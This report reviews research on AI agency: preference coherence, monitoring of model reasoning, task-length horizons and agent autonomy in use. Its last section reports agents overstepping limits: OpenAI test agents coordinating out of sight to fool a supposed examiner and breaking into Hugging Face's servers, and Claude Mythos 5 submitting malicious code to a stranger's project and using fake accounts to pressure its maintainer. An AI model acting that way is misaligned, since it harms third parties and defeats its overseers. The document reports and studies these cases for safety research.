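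Reading what models write is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool describes a plan to mislead the user, an investigator can test that description by intervening in the network. A description with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out such a plan, because the tool may have left it out.

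## Measurements of coherence in larger and more capable models

According to the money-pump argument, a capable system ought to have consistent preferences. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models become more coherent as they grow, meaning that their choices better fit the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. The results conflict, largely because the groups measured different things and called them all coherence.

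### A utility function fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

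They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because a model's answers vary, they treated it as if it drew a new utility for each outcome from a bell curve every time, then chose the outcome with the higher draw. If the curve for outcome $x$ has average $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

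The function $\Phi$ turns the number in brackets into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, both with a variance of 0.5. The number in brackets is then 1, so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A program adjusts each outcome's average utility and variance until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

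Such a fit can easily fail, because each outcome's single bell curve has to account for its comparisons with all the others. No set of averages could reproduce a cycle of preferences like the one in the money pump.

The fit improved as models grew. Cycles became rarer, and the largest models produced them in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are cycles. Larger models were also more decisive.

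Mazeika and colleagues then tested choices involving chance. An agent that maximises expected utility values a coin flip between two prizes at the average of their utilities, and larger models came closer to doing so. They also came closer to valuing a situation by its likely outcomes, as an agent with instrumental goals would. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

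Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger. A more modest explanation is that larger models have learned more about what people prefer and give the usual answer more reliably. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more, and the researchers think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text. But people would not endorse all of the preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

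*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles. On its scale, where 1 means no cycles, the small Qwen 3 8B scored 0.957, while Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's most advanced models in the study scored 1.000.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a fixed list of statements may not predict choices about anything else. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by altering some of Mazeika and colleagues' statements. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each statement by changing one property, which made a ladder of seven statements including the original. For a statement about a recession, the ladder might run from a long depression to a brief slowdown. After people reviewed the ladders and another model checked that their order was clear, 100 of 146 remained.

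The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers a mild recession to some other outcome, it should also prefer a milder one to that outcome. So it should choose a better rung at least as often as a worse one.

Comparing one ladder with one statement gives seven such shares, each based on 20 trials. A model that chose the rungs 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass that comparison. If the fifth share were 45%, the model would fail, because it would be choosing the fifth rung less often than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model has 3,000 of these seven-share curves, and its score is the percentage that never fall.

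| Model | Score without reasoning first | Score with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%, far below the nearly 100% that Ajayi and colleagues expect of a coherent system. Scores didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning before answering greatly improved the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models, but it helped Nemotron and Claude only slightly and lowered GLM's score.

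A model can score 74.3% while contradicting itself in fewer than a quarter of its choices, because a single dip fails a whole curve, and most curves came close to rising all the way. When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, with reasoning on, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time. The low scores therefore come from comparisons with other statements, where the model seems to judge each pair separately.

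The measure can also overstate a model's coherence. A model that rejected all seven rungs every time would pass, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically clear trend. Its score may be high partly because the changes had little effect on its choices.

These results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they seem to. Large models rarely contradict themselves outright, but their preferences don't reliably shift when an option improves slightly. The evidence on size is limited because it includes only three models from the GPT-5.4 family. Developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this makes the smaller models more coherent, though they didn't test it.

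### One ranking or several

Inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose a booking system ranks Lisbon above Porto above Faro a third of the time, Porto above Faro above Lisbon another third, and Faro above Lisbon above Porto the rest. Over many trials it will choose Lisbon over Porto, Porto over Faro, and Faro over Lisbon, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking the system used was consistent.

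*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. The models compared city populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

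Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. If every item is equally noisy, a model that picks $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time should pick $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

This doesn't quite rule out a single utility function, because Mazeika and colleagues' fit allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, and unequal noise can also break the rule. But no pattern of noise would let their fit reproduce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

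A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings in the mixture had no obvious relationship with a model's size. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas, compared with two or three for human respondents. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb many people's values from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. That would fit janus's account of a network that can write many characters, but the study did not look inside the networks.

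### Choices with consequences

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do whichever task they picked, whereas choices in the experiments described so far had no consequences. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, most of them real ones from the website Quora, and then answered the one it chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67 with capability) and stronger preferences (0.51).

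Some of this trend may come from weaker models that tend to choose whichever option is in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models that did this most, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened slightly, to −0.60. In another experiment, with professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included, because choosing by position is incoherent too. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but when a model stops choosing by position, this is weak evidence that it has gained a goal.

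The models did have some preferences that training doesn't obviously reward. Given a short and a long version of the same job, they chose the short one more often for dull work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a bigger difference. The models had this preference even though customers often want AI to do their dull work. Still, preferring one of two jobs on offer is very different from pursuing a project unprompted.

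Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

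The promise made no detectable difference. A panel of language models that wasn't told about the promises preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time. The models writing the entries could do better, since a prompt that urged them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they probably weren't ignoring the promises altogether, because they wrote worse entries when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

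Zhou and Ackerman's result limits how much anyone can infer from a well-fitting utility function. A model can rank outcomes very consistently without putting more work into the ones it ranks highest.

### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

Another approach is to study how models fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while a muddled one should make different mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

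$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model answers four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate. The one that always answers 7 makes the same mistake every time, so its error is all bias. The one that alternates between 7 and 13 is right on average, so its error is all variance.

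Most real tasks don't have numbers for answers, so Hägele and colleagues used numerical equivalents. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options. For programming, they recorded which automated tests each version of the code passed. They ran each task at least 30 times with models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

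Error-incoherence rose on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched answers on nearly every attempt at a two-choice question about being disconnected.

The effect of size depended on the experiment. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall, and their remaining mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to move towards it reliably.

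They also cite a 2023 survey by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group tended to seem less coherent to the other. This is evidence about how a few people use the word "coherent". The survey's question combined having a single fixed goal with not undermining oneself, and an entity can do one without the other. A thermostat may seem more coherent than a well-run large company because its goal is much simpler.

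### Two criticisms from LessWrong

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, accused Hägele and colleagues of selective emphasis. Their abstract highlights settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose with size. For example, error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

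The paper's results largely support this criticism. Llama 3's error-incoherence didn't trend upwards on one of the two question sets, even in the hardest group. The networks that imitated a step-by-step program are a clearer exception, but the critic points out that the smaller ones missed the target because they lacked ability, which is weak evidence about systems that can reach a target but pursue a different one. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and call the finding about longer reasoning and action their most robust.

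Another LessWrong critic raised a different objection to that finding, arguing that the difficulty of the questions could explain the whole pattern. Models reason longer about harder questions, and both people and models make more varied mistakes on them.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of questions by comparing a model's attempts at the same question. They divided these attempts into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the attempts with more reasoning, though accuracy was about the same. They found a similar difference in programming when they divided attempts by the number of actions.

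The critic accepts that the correlation is real but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who was answering. Another result from the paper suggests that length isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them. A long attempt may mostly be a sign that the model was unsure, which could still be a useful warning for anyone overseeing an agent.

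### What scattered errors leave out

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model that alternates between 9.99 and 10.01 when the answer is 10 has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum, though it is almost perfect. A broken model that always answers 0 has an error-incoherence of 0. A rise in the ratio could mean that a model has become more erratic, or only that its consistent errors have shrunk faster than its random ones.

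A consistent mistake also doesn't imply a wrong goal. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has a bias, but it isn't pursuing anything. Conversely, some goals require variation. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, but this would count as incoherence under a measure that treats one particular move as correct.

A commenter defended the paper's approach, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail consistently, because it would identify the best action for that goal and take it. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that a model is not such a system. The critic replied that a system hiding its goal would behave well during testing, so any errors it made then would reveal little about what it would do later.

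In the same discussion, one of the paper's researchers accepted part of the criticism, writing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

Even a system that really is inconsistent can be powerful. A commenter gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. Its departments may duplicate work or pursue conflicting goals, but a small, united company would still struggle to compete with it. Similarly, an AI system that wasted half its effort would achieve more than a perfectly organised one with a tenth of its ability.

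Scaffolds can also reduce some inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If a model's answers have a variance of 9, averages of nine independent answers have a variance of 1. This works when a model can answer a question again, but not after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. A scaffold could still compare several proposed actions before carrying one out.

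### Consistency during a task

To support the claim that larger models are more agentic, researchers would have to show that these models act consistently in pursuit of a goal over time. For example, a system looking for a flight to Lisbon on Monday should still be looking on Friday, after two cancellations and an unrelated request, unless someone has told it to stop.

Consistent stated preferences don't establish that a model is goal-directed. A chatbot could rank 500 outcomes with no cycles in its preferences and never do anything to bring one about. An agent also doesn't need to make consistent errors across separate runs. Suppose the traveller asks only for "somewhere warm", and her system picks Lisbon in half its runs and Faro in the rest. If it then keeps to its choice for a week and gets round every obstacle, it is strongly goal-directed in each run. Hägele and colleagues' measure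 would still count the difference between runs as variance if only Lisbon were correct.

Conversely, if the system chose a new destination every morning, it would cancel its own bookings and never arrive. A scaffold can prevent this by keeping the first choice in its record. The researcher who replied on LessWrong noted that their study hadn't examined whether the errors within a single run resemble one another, a question closer to what matters here.

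The nearest measurements test how long a task a model can complete, because a model that lost track of its goal halfway through would fail at long tasks. These tests use goals that people assign, so they can't show whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody gave it as persistently.

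## How long AI agents can work alone and how long people let them

The best-known figures for how long a task AI can complete use a method from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR chose to measure ability by task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. Companies that sell agents have records of how long customers let an agent run before stepping in. Of the three things that might grow with capability, METR's figures are about ability, while the companies' records are mostly about freedom.

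### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, METR records two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

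Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people $t$ minutes. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half.

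If a model has a time horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.69 (both invented numbers), its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length.

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is only 30 minutes. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model's 99% horizon would be 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

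The curve's shape was chosen for convenience and doesn't come from a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems and compared METR's curve with one on which every extra minute of human time cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. Both curves gave almost the same ranking of the models, but they can give different predictions for long tasks. For the invented model, the alternative curve gives a 6% chance of success on an eight-hour task, while METR's gives 20%.

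The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary greatly between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When such an agent fails a task, it will often fail again if rerun.

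Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

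### The figures in 2026

From 2019 through 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra, who works at METR. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra's middle guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

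METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks that were much longer or more open-ended, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially, with a doubling time of four months. That is much faster than the long-run pace in Cotra's post. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, whereas two doublings a year multiply it by four.

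The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a result that someone can check quickly. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but a researcher may need a year to learn whether a new direction was worth taking.

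Other measurements show a similar split. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

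This suggests that the booking system may improve faster at finding a ticket under £150 than at planning a holiday the traveller will enjoy. The system can check the price on the screen, but the traveller will not know whether she enjoyed the holiday until she gets home, and she may not report it.

### Equal multiples and unequal gains

METR's chart uses a scale on which every doubling takes up the same space, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two advances are equal by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how difficulty changes with the time a task takes people, rather than assuming that it rises by the same amount with each doubling.

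Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while the next tenfold increase would take a much larger improvement. The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for older models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original margins of error.

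Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result, it looked almost identical to the chart. So the chart may be a good record of general ability at these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are off. But they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. The tasks they analysed end at roughly 30 hours. Another flat stretch could lie beyond that, and a model that reached it would seem to leap ahead.

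The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed by more. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time could still be affected if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the horizons of the newest models would be too low.

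Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can show that each doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" is about task lengths and doesn't imply that intelligence or agency is growing at that rate. Task lengths are still useful for deciding which jobs to hand over to AI.

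The largest dispute is over how far the results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares those results with figures OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. Naam puts the best 80% time horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

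The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from an index that combines many benchmarks, not measured by METR, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its suite unreliable in May. Some staff requests may also have been impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. But we would expect a gap in this direction from METR's own research. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

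### What users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers measured each "turn", which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

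Anthropic argues that this growth didn't come only from better models. The longest turns grew smoothly, but they should have jumped with each new model if ability alone determined how long the agent worked. Smooth growth fits gradual causes, such as users learning to trust the agent and trying it on bigger jobs, or engineers improving the product. If users were giving the same model longer jobs in December than in November, it could probably have handled some of those jobs in November. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

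The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A better model may finish the same job sooner just as users begin to give it longer jobs, and these opposite effects on turn length could hide a jump. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models had not become less capable. Anthropic suggests this may be because new customers doubled the number of users by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more limited office work. This supports the view that turn length depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

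Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent from early on, so the figures don't show how much any one person's habits changed.

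The agent also limits its own running time. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Turn length therefore depends on when the model chooses to stop as well as on how long the user lets it run, and Anthropic notes that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency.

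People supervised difficult work less. Among the individual actions that other companies' software requested from Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but at that rate an agent would take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the records to April 2026, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It measures who makes the decisions rather than how long the agent runs. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, about five for novices and 12 for experts. People who knew the subject well therefore got more independent work out of the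 agent, possibly because they could describe what they wanted more precisely.

Both studies of Claude Code sessions cover interactive use, in which a person is at least nominally present. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that run work in the background or on a schedule. It also describes setups in which a controlling agent takes jobs from a queue and people step in only when something fails. The June study excludes non-interactive use, which it reports as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes the longest unattended runs.

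### Five hours and 42 minutes

METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compares this with its own finding that 99.9% of Claude Code turns ended within about 42 minutes, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable because METR's measures human working time and its own measures the agent's.

The gap is much smaller after a rough conversion to human working time. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about three and a half hours of human work, which isn't far from the limit METR measured. The typical turn is still far below that limit, at under four minutes of human work, but it may be short only because the user asked for something small.

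Some of the remaining gap is also sensible caution. A company that has to fix every failure would be unwise to hand over five-hour jobs that fail half the time, particularly since METR tests models in settings where mistakes have no real consequences. The relevant limit for such a company might be the 80% or 99% horizon. If the internal figures that Naam cites are typical, with 80% success only on tasks of about ten minutes, many users who let their agents work alone only briefly are judging them correctly. The best evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Even this might only show that the models improved and needed less help.

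Anthropic can see only its own customers, and nearly half the agent actions it sampled were in software engineering, where people can easily test the results. It used Claude to classify the records, and Claude sometimes recorded that a person was involved when no one was. Anthropic also can't see what happens outside its systems, so customers may be reviewing work that appears unsupervised. Some of the most alarming actions in the records were probably security tests.

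Neither success rates on METR's tasks nor running times in Claude Code show whether a model has goals of its own. METR sets the goal of every task, and a long turn in Claude Code may come from an agent that is stuck. Users made 17% of their interruptions because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. To learn about the agent's goals, an observer would need to know what it did when it could finish the task only by going beyond its permissions, which these measures don't show.

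## Incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test in which many of the tasks had no permitted solution. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Reports on such cases show what agents do when they can't finish a task within the rules.

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary examiner

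The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a practice program to attack through one specified flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions said that getting the flag without using the specified flaw would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be beaten through that flaw, which they hadn't intended.

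The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

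OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service, and some found they could leave messages there. One agent that had concluded that its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

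The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, and would have received full marks for submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an examiner would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool an examiner they only believed was there. One of them became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

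This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for records of other test runs there that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part in total. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

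METR inferred the agents' aim from the message board and from about 1,300 records of runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. It concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The coordinator's behavior also supports this conclusion. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running the practice programs, which would let the agents swap them for easier ones. When the agents it had sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires this kind of change, in which a system drops a plan that no longer leads to its goal. However, the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

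The case also shows that knowing a system's goal but not its beliefs can lead to badly wrong predictions. Someone who knew only that the agents were trying to pass the test and had the correct flags would have expected them to submit the flags and stop.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. An agent concerned only with its own score would avoid this, so the volunteers could have adopted a goal on behalf of the group. However, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told one agent that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its flag and the examiner would disqualify it. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the volunteers may have been helping out of habit.

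The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one called another agent's uploads malicious and decided not to take part, in a passage that a reader singled out in the LessWrong discussion of the report.

METR's three researchers had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, so they couldn't replay a run with one fact changed to see whether the agent would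 act differently.

### A real person taken for part of the exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was able to do such replays after its own incident that month. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That model took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models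 hacking during testing* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

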